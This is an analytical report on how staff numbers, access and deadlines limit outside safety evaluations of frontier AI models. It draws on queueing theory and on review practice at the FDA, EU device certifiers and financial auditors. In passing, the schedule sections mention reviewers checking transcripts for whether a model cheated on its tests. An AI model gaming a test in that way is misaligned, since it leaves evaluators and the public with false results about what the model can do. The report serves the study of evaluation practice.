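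Other developers also give testers little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks, though it didn't say how many testers or which models.

METR had ten days in September, so longer windows still exist, but they may not be typical. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier".

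Chan says evaluators get short windows and limited access because they depend on companies' goodwill, which a larger evaluator would need just as much. Like METR, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, objects to waiting until just before release to start evaluating. Starting earlier would give evaluators more time if the developer let them see the unfinished model.

### An illustrative 15-day schedule

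This example uses invented figures. A major release in the earlier workload took six people four weeks. The agreement is already in place, so they now spend one week preparing and have a window of 15 working days. In the preparation week, they build the environment, choose 100 tasks and write down which results would count as dangerous. One in five of the 600 attempts will look suspicious.

The critical path is the chain of steps that determines how long the evaluation takes, because each step must wait for the one before it. A day's delay in any of these steps delays the report by a day.

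| Working days | Step | Who does it | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check access and usage limits | Engineer and the developer's contact | **Yes** |
| 1–2 | Make final changes to the choice of tests | Subject experts | No |
| 2 | Connect the model and try a few tasks | Engineers | **Yes** |
| 3–5 | Elicit ability on practice tasks | Elicitation specialists | **Yes** |
| 6–9 | Run 600 attempts, day and night | One engineer | **Yes** |
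| 7–9 | Read transcripts from the previous day | Everyone else | **Yes**, if they fall behind |
| 8–11 | Draft the description of methods | Lead, between other tasks | No |
| 10–11 | Read the last transcripts and settle disagreements | Everyone | **Yes** |
| 12 | Interpret the results | Lead, statistician and experts | **Yes** |
| 13–14 | Check facts and agree redactions | The developer's staff and the lead | **Yes** |
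| 15 | Finish the report | Lead and editor | **Yes** |

The 600 attempts produce 120 suspicious transcripts, 30 on each day of runs. Five reviewers can together read 30 a day, so they just keep up. Doubling the number of reviewers would save only about half a day, because they would spend much of their time waiting for new transcripts. If the developer let the team run twice as many attempts at once, the runs would finish two days earlier, but the five reviewers would fall behind and the report would come out no sooner. Doubling both the reviewers and the attempts run at once would save two days.

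The schedule has no spare time, so if the developer takes three extra days to fix an account, the team loses three days of testing unless the release date moves. Any evaluation the team has booked for the following week may also start late.

Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, so even 15 working days is short by their standard. The team in this example can do somewhat better because it already has suitable tests and a tested environment. If it had to build either from scratch, it would need a different schedule.

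### The same evaluation in five days

Suppose the developer brings the release forward and leaves the team only five working days. The team checks access and connects the model on the first day. It skips elicitation and reuses the prompts from its last evaluation. The runs take the second and third days, which leaves time for three attempts at each task instead of six. On the fourth day, the team reads transcripts in the morning and interprets the results in the afternoon. The developer checks the draft on the fifth morning, and the team finishes the report that afternoon.

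The 300 attempts produce 60 suspicious transcripts. The reviewers read 30 on the third day and 15 on the fourth morning, which leaves a quarter of the 60 unread.

| Conclusion | With 15 days | With 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | Yes, if the tests bring it out | Yes, if the old prompts bring it out |
| The model probably lacks a dangerous ability | Yes, with stated limits | No, because nobody tried to improve on the old prompts |
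| Cheating did not distort the score | Yes, if the reviewers can agree | No, because 15 suspicious transcripts remain unread |
| The model is slightly better than the last one | Perhaps | No; only a large difference would be clear |
| The model can keep working for three days | Perhaps, on a few long tasks | No, because the runs last two days |

The smaller number of attempts weakens negative results in particular. Suppose a model fails all n attempts at an important task. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest plausible value of p, which is about 39% after six failures and about 63% after three. After three failures, the model could therefore still be more likely to succeed than fail on any given attempt.

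If the model instead breaks into a well-built test system on the second day and reviewers confirm that it didn't cheat, the finding is as good as it would have been after three weeks. A five-day evaluation can therefore give a developer reason to delay a release, but it gives much less reason to go ahead with one.

Eighteen people working for five days provide the same 90 person-days as six people working for 15. They could read every suspicious transcript and write the report faster. But they would face the same limit on runs and wait just as long for the developer's comments, and they would still have no time to improve the prompts before the runs began. An earlier snapshot of the model might help more than the twelve extra people, because the original six could use it to work on elicitation before the window opened. They would then need to check on the first day whether the finished model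 responded to the same prompts.

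## Calculating team size and finding what limits the pace

Twelve extra people would have added little to the five-day evaluation, because the slowest steps didn't depend on how many people were working. Over a year, team size also affects how long a new model waits before anyone is free to examine it.

### From workload to waiting time

The example workload, based on a count of releases and organisational reviews, is 20 jobs a year, which take 240 person-weeks in total. If each person works 46 weeks a year, with 24 spent on checks and 22 on training, security, administration and building tests, ten people supply exactly the 240 person-weeks needed.

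Ten people would be enough if each job arrived just as the last one ended. In practice, two releases may come in the same week, and one has to wait. A fully committed team has no spare time to catch up, so its backlog keeps growing.

The length of the wait depends on three quantities:

- Utilisation, written ρ, is the share of the team's checking time that is already committed. Thirteen people supply 312 person-weeks, so ρ is 240/312, or 77%.
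- Mean job time, written τ, is how many weeks the team takes over an average job once it has started. The average job needs 12 person-weeks. Thirteen people get through six person-weeks of checks in a calendar week, so τ is two weeks.
- Job variability, written c², is the variance of the job sizes divided by the square of their mean. The jobs in the example need 24, 12 or 6 person-weeks, which gives a variance of 64.8 and a c² of 64.8/144, or 0.45. If all jobs were the same size, c² would be zero.

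For jobs that arrive at random, Felix Pollaczek published a formula in 1930 that gives the average wait before work starts. It belongs to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × τ

| People | Utilisation | Mean job time | Mean wait | Mean wait if every job takes 10% more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 2.6 weeks | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
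| 11 | 91% | 2.4 weeks | 17 weeks | Grows without limit |
| 13 | 77% | 2.0 weeks | 5 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 16 | 63% | 1.6 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

The first term, ρ/(1 − ρ), accounts for most of the difference. It is 10 for a team of 11, about 3.3 for a team of 13 and about 1.7 for a team of 16. Going from 11 people to 13 therefore cuts the wait by 12 weeks, while adding another three people cuts it by only three more weeks. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of a launch every 23 days, five more models would come out during a 17-week wait.

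Small teams are also vulnerable to departures. If one person leaves a team of 13, the average wait rises from about five weeks to eight. With a team of 11, the same loss makes the backlog grow without limit, and finding and training a replacement could take half a year.

The team of 16 has 144 unassigned person-weeks of checking time a year. A manager under pressure to save money may want to fill that time with another project. If people can't pause the project when a model arrives, utilisation and the wait both go back up. Building new tests is a better use of the time, because researchers can usually interrupt it for a week or two.

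### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the whole team works on one job at a time and finishes twice as fast if the team doubles. This roughly fits a major release in the example, which was assigned six people for four weeks, because thirteen people who each spend 24 weeks on checks are equivalent to six people checking all year. It fits a minor release less well. The example assigned three people for two weeks, while the formula assumes six people would finish in one, and there may not be enough separate tasks to keep six people busy.

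The calculation also assumes one queue and interchangeable staff. Suppose the 13 people form two equal groups, one for biology and one for hacking, each with half the jobs. The biologists may then have nothing to do while hacking jobs pile up. Utilisation is still 77%, but each group takes twice as long over a job, so the average wait doubles to about ten weeks.

A scarce specialist can be overloaded in a team that seems to have time to spare. Suppose the average job needs two person-weeks of elicitation and only two people in a team of 16 can do it. If the year's jobs need 40 person-weeks of elicitation and those two people have 48 available, they are 83% committed, while the team average is 63%. If one of them leaves, elicitation work will pile up however many engineers the team hires. A manager should therefore calculate utilisation for each speciality as well as for the whole team.

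Assuming random arrivals may be too pessimistic for a team that covers one developer. The gaps between Anthropic's thirteen launches in 2026 ranged from 6 to 49 days, but they varied less than random gaps would, with a variance divided by squared mean of about 0.4 instead of 1. A common approximation accounts for this by replacing the 1 in (1 + c²) with 0.4. The waits for teams of 11, 13 and 16 people then fall to about 10, 3 and 1 weeks.

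A team that covers several developers could face the opposite problem, since rivals may rush out models in response to one another. If releases bunched enough to make the figure 2, the wait with a team of 13 would be about eight weeks.

New people also take up their colleagues' time. If everyone lost half a week of checking time a year for each person beyond the tenth, sixteen people would supply 336 person-weeks instead of 384, and the wait would be about 3.4 weeks instead of two. Hiring would still help at this size, but by less than the table shows.

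These waits are long-run averages. A new team of 11 starts with no backlog and might take years to reach an average wait of 17 weeks, by which time its workload would have changed. Developers may also launch a model without waiting for the team, so a staff shortage can lead to skipped or shortened checks instead of a long queue. The formula is better for comparing team sizes than for predicting when a particular check will start.

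### Steps that more people cannot shorten

In the 15-day schedule, the automated runs took four days, checking access took one and the developer's review took two. Tripling the team would not shorten those seven days. Elicitation took another three days and is hard to divide among people, so even a very large team would struggle to finish in under ten days.

The effect of a fixed step on the queue depends on whether staff can work on other jobs in the meantime. If they can start another job while the developer reviews a draft, the review delays one report but uses little of the team's capacity. If secrecy rules prevent them from working on another company's model, or they have to stay on call during the runs, other jobs wait too.

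When several evaluators share an access point, waits rise steeply as their combined demand approaches the usage limit, just as they do for an overcommitted team. Near that limit, an evaluator that hires more engineers and starts more runs could slow down everyone's results, including its own.

### Staffing estimates from other industries

A government planning an institute may want to estimate how many staff it needs before it has a list of jobs. Stein and colleagues made two rough estimates in 2024. For the first, they asked specialists how many people it would take to audit one advanced model, or one significant update to a model. Eleven replied, including three who worked for AI developers and three on government teams that audited advanced AI.

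The specialists estimated staffing needs one to three years ahead, assuming the risks proved serious. Automated benchmark tests would need only a few people for a week, and the technical part of a cybersecurity audit would need two to five people for a month. Expert red-teaming and three other demanding kinds of test would each need 10 to 100 people for a month. That tenfold range is too wide for a staffing plan, and the specialists stressed how uncertain their estimates were.

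Elsewhere in the study, Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. A dozen people working for a month would provide about 52 person-weeks. The example workload allows 24 person-weeks for all the checks on a major release, so the examination is fairly light by this standard.

The second estimate takes the number of public staff who audit each of several American industries, divides it by that industry's yearly revenue, and multiplies the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI market in 2024. The last column of the table applies the same ratios to a market of $100 billion.

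| Industry | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 | 6,700 |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 | 2,900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 14 | 250–400 | 1,400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 650 |
| Financial securities | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 | 20 |

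Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains as risky and as concentrated in a few companies as nuclear power or aviation. They call the figures first approximations and acknowledge that revenue may not track the demand for audits.

The figures are even less reliable than that suggests. The nuclear row contains an arithmetical error. The study lists 36 staff and revenue of $0.36 billion, which is 100 staff per billion and would scale to 2,500 people, not 1,250 to 2,000. The revenue figures also measure different things. For aircraft, the study uses sales of the product that officials inspect, but for nuclear plants and power grids it uses spending on cybersecurity. That market is so small that even a few inspectors produce a high ratio of staff to revenue. If the study had used electricity sales,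 the ratios would have been tiny.

Revenue is a poor guide to team size even when the arithmetic is correct, as the $100 billion column shows. If revenue quadrupled because four times as many customers paid for the same models, the aircraft ratio would give about 2,900 auditors instead of about 720, with no more models to test. A price war could cut revenue while developers released models faster than before.

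Counting jobs gives a better estimate. A public body that covers five developers, each with the example workload, needs 1,200 person-weeks a year, or 50 fully committed people. It needs about 65 people to have as much slack as the team of 13.

Suppose the body puts a dozen people on each of three threats for a month at every major release. Five developers with six major releases each would require 4,680 person-weeks, even if the body did nothing else. That is about 195 fully committed people, or 250 with the same slack. "Hundreds" may therefore be right, but mainly because the body examines each model so deeply. A government that wanted lighter checks could manage with far fewer people.

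### The dispute over staff and access

These calculations only help if a staff shortage is what slows the checks. People in the field have disagreed about this since at least 2024, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the new version, suggested that strong outside audits would make the policy more ambitious. In the discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee said they knew of no outside organisation that could then carry out such an audit, and cited METR's disclaimer as an example. A critic replied that METR had been keen to try, but had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

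Someone from METR then wrote in the discussion that METR was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice for all the top developers. But they said companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for work that takes little labour, such as giving feedback on a draft policy or having one METR employee observe a company's processes.

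Both sides had an interest in their answer, since a developer looks better if no qualified auditor exists and an evaluator looks better if companies are shutting it out. METR's account is more convincing because METR admitted a weakness of its own and named jobs that one or two people could have done. A lack of staff is a poor explanation for why those jobs weren't done.

Anthropic's own testing suggests that staff time can limit the pace of evaluation even when access to the model doesn't. The company's first policy required an evaluation every three months, and the 2024 revision extended this to six. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the explanation that the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It didn't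 blame the schedule, but rushed testers might well skip that step.

By the summer of 2026, METR said its problem was a shortage of researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* presents slow growth in the number of capable evaluators as the organisation's most immediate concern.

In late 2025, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor and supervise junior ones, which made organisations extremely selective and kept promising candidates out. If audit teams have the same shortage, a manager who adds five juniors may slow down the two seniors who have to check their work. The interviews covered AI safety as a whole, though, and MATS, as a training organisation, has a stake in the subject.

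Better evidence on hiring is hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) compiled the published material on the subject in late April. It also reports that senior people are scarce, but notes that in many cases the only available sources are outdated or unreliable.

Other evaluators still complained mainly about access in 2026, and the problems Axios reported in July did not include hiring. Jacob Krell, the security executive who doubts six people can audit Anthropic, sees a shortage of staff once access is generous. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that he has seen two-person audits of large computer systems run into the same problem.

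These accounts are consistent if the main limit on pace has changed over time. METR lacked access in 2024 and has gained a good deal since. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected during METR's 11 weeks with the company's data. METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. At 240 person-weeks each, full coverage of all five would take 1,200 person-weeks a year. METR's 25 technical staff would supply 600 if each spent 24 weeks on checks. On these invented workloads, METR would have enough staff for only about half the work, even with perfect access at every company.

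SecureBio was limited by access instead, as it had four days to test OpenAI's Astra model. The two evaluators need different remedies, so a general claim that the field is short of staff, or short of access, would mislead one of them.

### Measuring what limits a team

A team can find what limits its pace by recording what each job was waiting for each day. The record needs only a few categories, such as waiting for a free team member, waiting for the developer, waiting for runs to finish, and the team's own work. In an invented example, two teams each take 30 working days from request to report.

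| Where the days went | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for someone on the team to be free | 14 | 1 |
| Waiting for accounts, answers or redactions | 3 | 14 |
| Waiting for runs to finish | 4 | 6 |
| The team's own work | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

If each team doubled its staff, it would at best halve the time its own work takes and remove nearly all the waiting for a free person. Team A would then finish in about 12 days and Team B in about 25. Team B would save more time, seven days, if the developer answered twice as fast, and it could do so without hiring anyone.

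The record should cover every day of a job, because utilisation alone can mislead. Engineers may look fully occupied when they are restarting runs that hit a usage limit, and adding engineers would then lead to more restarts, not faster progress. Unfinished work is often a better clue to what is slowing the job.

| Sign | Likely limit | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A model is ready to test, but nobody starts for weeks | Staff | Hiring, or fewer commitments |
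| One speciality is nearly fully committed while others have time | A particular skill | Training or borrowing a specialist |
| Staff are ready, but accounts or answers are late | Access | A named contact and agreed response times |
| The window closes with planned runs unfinished | Usage limits or computing | A higher limit, more machines or an earlier snapshot |
| The runs are complete, but transcripts remain unread | Reviewers | More reviewers or better sorting software |
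| Everything is finished, but reviewers can't agree what it means | The science | New tests and clearer thresholds |

A manager can check the diagnosis by changing one thing at a time. The team might ask for twice the usage limit at the next release and borrow two reviewers for the one after. Releases differ too much for total times to be usefully compared, so the manager should look at the step the change was meant to shorten. If two extra reviewers don't reduce the number of unread transcripts, the team probably needs something other than more reviewers.

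Outside evaluators and developers should keep the record together, since each will otherwise tend to blame the other. The person from METR suggested in 2024 how this could work for evaluations that never take place. If a developer had a formal agreement with METR and METR was too busy to run a test, the two would normally tell the public that the developer had done its part. A published list of missed evaluations, each with an agreed reason, would be better evidence about staffing and access than the interviews and comments available now.

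The team can use the same records to measure its performance. For pace, it can report the median time from first access to a usable conclusion. For coverage, it can report the share of the year's planned jobs that reached a conclusion before the decision they were meant to inform. Depth is harder to measure, but the team can ask a second group to repeat a sample of its work, and it can count the serious problems that others later find in models it has checked. That count will be too low if nobody else examines those models closely.

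A manager who rewards only pace will probably get shorter and shallower checks. The team could halve its median time and shrink its queue by replacing each major evaluation with a light one. Reporting the person-weeks spent on each job, the share of planned attempts completed, and the share of suspicious transcripts read would make that change visible.

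## What staff numbers and deadlines did to reviews in other industries

In 1992, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more staff and a set of deadlines at the same time. The FDA, which decides whether new medicines can go on sale in the United States, had too few reviewers, and American patients often waited for drugs that Europeans could already buy. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge drug companies and spend the money on reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to review most applications within a fixed time.

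### More drug reviewers and faster approvals

A company pays one fee when it applies and yearly fees for its factories and for products already on sale. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. By 2001, fees covered about half the cost of drug review.

The agency first aimed to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and later within 10. It had six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments. If it missed these goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its reviewers.

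Most of the figures in this table come from *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The staff figure for 2004 comes from the FDA's 2005 white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*.

| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products | 1,277 in 1992 | 2,346 in 2000; 2,503 in 2004 |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months in 1993 | 14 months in 2001 |
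| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months in 1993 | 6 months in 2001 |
| Median approval time, biological products | 15 months in 1993 | 22 months in 2001 |
| Staff on the FDA's other work | 7,736 in 1992 | 6,571 in 2000 |

Drug approval times fell a great deal as the FDA's staff numbers rose, but other things changed too. The agency bought computers for its reviewers and gave companies clearer guidance on what to submit. Campaigners had also pressed it to approve drugs for AIDS and other deadly diseases faster.

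Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tried to isolate the effect of staff numbers by comparing 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. They found that review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies. This is evidence against the suspicion that company money by itself made reviewers hurry.

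The estimate of 3.3 months saved per hundred extra staff can't hold over a large range. The FDA added 1,069 review staff between 1992 and 2000, which at that rate would have cut 35 months from a process that took 27. The study also found only a correlation between staff and speed, since nobody assigned the extra reviewers at random and much else changed over the two decades. The added staff still plausibly caused part of the improvement, because the agency had a backlog and reviewers do the work that was delayed.

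Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, credit the user-fee law with about two-thirds of the fall in drug approval times between 1991 and 2002. Approval times were already falling by 1.7% a year before the law. That trend alone would have cut the typical time from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002, or by about 16% (the paper's figure of 6% is an arithmetic error). The typical time actually fell to 14.2 months.

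That share depends on the old trend continuing, which nobody can check. It also combines the effects of money and deadlines, because the law introduced them together. Most of the gain came early, with approval times falling by about 7.6% a year in the programme's first five years and 3.6% a year in the next five. This fits the waiting-time formula, in which extra staff help most when a team is badly overcommitted.

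Approval times for biological products, which companies make from living sources, did not improve steadily under the same programme. The median rose to 32 months in 1995, fell to 12 in 1997 and was back up to 22 by 2001. The FDA approved few of these products each year, so a handful of difficult cases could move the median. FDA officials also told GAO that the technology was new and complex, and that some companies struggled to show that they could make the same product consistently. Others submitted applications with serious clinical or safety problems. Extra reviewers could not supply the evidence missing from such applications, although they could read them sooner.

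The user-fee programme still pays for FDA reviewers, and its current version runs until the end of the 2027 fiscal year, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median review time of 11.7 months for the novel products that the agency approved in 2024. The median had been rising gradually, and the agency was missing more of its target dates.

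### What the agency did to meet its goals

The deadlines required the FDA to finish its review and send the company a letter. The letter could approve the drug, refuse it or declare it "approvable" if the company settled certain issues. When reviewers found a problem late, an approvable letter let them meet the deadline without making a final decision. The company then sent in more material and a second round of review began.

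Both the agency and the industry acknowledged that this was happening. The share of the FDA's standard approvals that had needed only one round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. Over roughly the same period, approval times for standard drugs with wholly new active ingredients rose from 13 months to 20. Berndt and colleagues found that the agency could meet its 12-month goal for reviews while the slowest tenth of approvals took 42 months or more. An AI audit team could make its record look better in the same way by delivering every report on time and marking the hard questions "inconclusive".

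Congress renewed the law in 1997 with shorter deadlines and a new duty to advise companies while they were still developing their drugs. In 2001, the FDA held 1,361 meetings to give this advice. A typical one involved 17 reviewers from six disciplines. Reviewers estimated that a full meeting, including preparation, took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. Even at 125 hours each, 1,361 meetings would take about 95 people working 1,800 hours a year. Not every meeting needed all six disciplines, but the example shows how much of a larger staff's time can go into talking to the companies it reviews.

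Reviewers said they were skipping training to keep up, and many left. In the three years after the renewal, turnover in most of the FDA's scientific review jobs was higher than at other federal health agencies. FDA officials blamed the workload, though some reviewers might have left anyway because their experience was in demand elsewhere.

Drug review became faster, but the fee system contributed to cuts elsewhere in the FDA. To collect fees, the agency had to keep up its own spending on drug review, and it usually spent more than the minimum to be safe. It also had to find about $250 million for pay rises that Congress had not funded. It did so largely by cutting staff in areas without fees, such as food safety and medical devices. By 2002 it was inspecting fewer device manufacturers and no longer routinely visited those that made lower-risk products.

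An AI institute that charges a fee for testing new releases could face the same pressure. The fee would protect the staff who test public models, so managers short of money would look for savings in work that no fee funds, such as checks on internal models or on a company's security.

The fees were also an unreliable source of income. Between 1998 and 2002, the FDA collected about $57 million less than it had expected because companies submitted fewer applications. Its workload rose over the same years, and it had to use savings to keep its reviewers.

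### Approvals just before the deadline

People worried from the start that faster reviews would let dangerous drugs through. GAO found that companies had withdrawn 5.34% of the drugs approved from 1997 to 2000 for safety reasons, against 1.56% of those approved from 1993 to 1996. But over longer periods the rate rose only slightly, from 3.10% for drugs approved in the eight years before the law to 3.47% for those approved in the eight years after. The FDA objected, probably rightly, that there were too few withdrawals to compare four-year periods. Some withdrawals also followed misuse by doctors and patients, or side effects too rare for any trial to detect.

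In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who led the staffing study, and two colleagues published a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs within the deadline system rather than comparing periods. For drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high as for drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

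FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the finding. Carpenter's team corrected some entries and published revised estimates but stood by the main conclusion.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a longer series of drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Using 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008, they first estimated the chance, in each month of a review, that the FDA would approve a drug that was still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

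For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and approvals in the tenth month became much more common when the deadline moved to ten. The drop after ten months was too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, this is good evidence that the deadlines affected when reviewers decided, because it is hard to think of another cause that would have moved decisions to the same months.

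The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs from 1993 onwards, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had higher odds than the others of a new black-box warning (3.27 times) and of a safety withdrawal (6.92 times). If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, about 12% of the deadline drugs would be. Companies were also more likely to stop selling some form of the deadline drugs, but that difference could have been due to chance.

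A difficult drug may take reviewers right up to the deadline and also cause more trouble afterwards. The difficulty would then explain both the timing and the harm, and a longer deadline would not have helped. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the novelty of the drug, its priority and the company's experience. They also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the law, when there was no deadline, and the pattern remained. These checks weaken the objection but don't remove it, because no database records everything that makes a drug hard to judge.

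Records from the agency's advisory committees suggest that a deadline could do harm by cutting short the end of a review, when reviewers settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing known risks. The comparable stage of an AI evaluation is the last few days, when the team reads the remaining transcripts and agrees what the result means.

Any judgement of the deadlines also has to count the benefits of faster approval. According to the FDA's white paper, companies launched 8% of new drugs first in the United States between 1980 and 1992, and 50% in 2003 and 2004. Patients who got an effective drug a year earlier benefited. Carpenter's group did not try to work out in either study whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

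### Europe's queue for device certificates

The EU raised its standards for medical devices before it had enough people to apply them. Private organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk devices. Manufacturers choose and pay these bodies, and national authorities supervise them. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that a company had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid European certificate. In 2017, EU lawmakers adopted stricter rules that required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and moved some products into higher risk classes.

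Every notified body also had to apply for designation again and be inspected by national and EU officials. The first one passed in January 2019. About 20 had passed when the new rules took effect in May 2021, and 36 had by January 2023, compared with around 80 at one time under the old rules. The EU had therefore increased the work on each device while reducing the number of organisations allowed to do it.

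When the European Commission asked lawmakers for more time in January 2023, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules by the previous October and issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Nearly 23,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire by May 2024, but the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then.

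To replace all the old certificates in the remaining 19 months, they would have had to issue about 1,100 a month. Their forecast implied about 260. The real gap was somewhat smaller, because manufacturers didn't want to renew every certificate and a new one can cover several old ones, but no plausible adjustment would have closed it.

Lawmakers instead postponed the rules, which they had already delayed from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023, they let manufacturers keep selling the highest-risk devices under old certificates until the end of 2027, and most others until the end of 2028. Manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and could not significantly change the device in the meantime. So thousands of products stayed on sale under the standard that lawmakers had judged inadequate in 2017.

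These figures describe a backlog and do not measure the effect of any one cause. The stricter rules, the smaller number of certifying bodies and the pandemic all came within a few years, and there was no similar market without them for comparison. The Commission also said that many manufacturers were badly prepared, and a notified body can't certify a device from an incomplete file, even with twice the staff. A shortage of reviewers was very likely part of the problem, since applications arrived about four times as fast as certificates went out. The figures do not show whether patients became safer.

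For AI, the order of events matters more than the numbers. Lawmakers who require audits by accredited auditors should expect accreditation to take years, and should start it well before the audits fall due. Illinois has avoided this delay by requiring auditors to be competent but not licensed, so nobody will have checked them beforehand.

### Accountants in the busy season

Financial auditors work to an annual deadline. Most American public companies end their financial year in December and have to file audited accounts within 60 to 90 days, depending on their size. Audit offices are therefore overworked from January to March and much quieter in the summer.

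López and Peters (2012) studied whether audits suffer when more of an office's work comes from clients with the same year-end month. In offices where that share was higher, clients' accounts had larger "abnormal accruals", which are adjustments to profit that the company's business doesn't readily explain, and clients were more likely to narrowly reach a profit target. Both are signs that an auditor may have let a company flatter its results, though honest companies can show them too. The study is correlational, and companies with a December year-end may differ from others in ways that affect their accounts.

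Auditors think long hours reduce the quality of their work. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 700 auditors, who were working on average five hours a week beyond the point at which they believed quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it at the height of the season. The survey collected opinions and didn't measure quality, and people who resent long hours may be more inclined to blame them for mistakes. But auditors know which steps they skipped, and researchers can't learn that from published accounts.

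From 2003, the US financial regulator shortened the filing period for larger companies from 90 days to 75, and later to 60 for the largest. Companies that already filed early could carry on as before, but those that had used the full period had to speed up. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that the quality of reported profits fell where the change put audits under more time pressure. This comes closer to showing a cause than a comparison of busy and quiet offices does, because the regulator imposed the change. But the companies' own accountants also had to hurry, so auditors may not have been responsible for all of the decline.

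Goodwin and Wu (2016) found no general link in Australia between the number of clients an audit partner had and the quality of the audits. They argued that firms give more clients to the partners who can handle them. So even if the busiest evaluator on an AI audit team also produces the best reports, it doesn't follow that the others could take on as much.

More recently, the profession has been short of staff all year round. The number of accountants and auditors working in the United States fell by more than 300,000, or about 17%, between 2019 and 2021. Inspectors from the national body that oversees auditors found that the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion rose from 34% in 2021 to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024.

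These yearly totals have no comparison group, so they can't establish that the shortage of accountants was to blame. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figures don't represent all audits. Remote work also spread in the same years, which made it harder to supervise junior staff. Results improved in 2024 even though accountants had not suddenly returned to the profession.

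The evidence is firmer on one cause of the shortage, longer education requirements. American states gradually began to require 150 hours of university credit for an accountant's licence, about a year more than an ordinary degree. Because they did so at different times, Barrios (2022) could compare states that had adopted the rule with states that had not. The number of new candidates fell by roughly 15%, and accountants who qualified under the stricter rule did no better in their later careers. The rule seems to have kept out good candidates along with weak ones. The same could happen with AI auditors if accreditation required years of study.

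### How much of this applies to AI

A drug stays the same molecule throughout a ten-month review, but Anthropic, at its 2026 pace, would launch about 13 models in that time. So the drug figures can't be converted into weeks saved per extra AI evaluator, though their general pattern might carry over, with the largest gains coming first.

Standards are also less settled in AI. Drug reviewers had decades of practice judging clinical trials by the time their numbers doubled. The erratic record of biological products is probably the closer comparison, because those products were also new, and reviewers and companies were still working out what counted as good evidence. Stein and colleagues advise government AI institutes to build their expertise by carrying out audits themselves, so extra staff might help more in later years than in the first.

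Fees from AI developers would be even less stable than the FDA's because there are so few developers. Suppose an institute covers five developers, each with 15 releases a year, and is funded by a fee on each release. If one developer stops releasing models for six months, the institute loses a tenth of its yearly income, although that developer may still be training models that need checking. A fee per release would also give developers a reason to describe a new model as a minor update. A yearly charge on each developer would avoid both problems.

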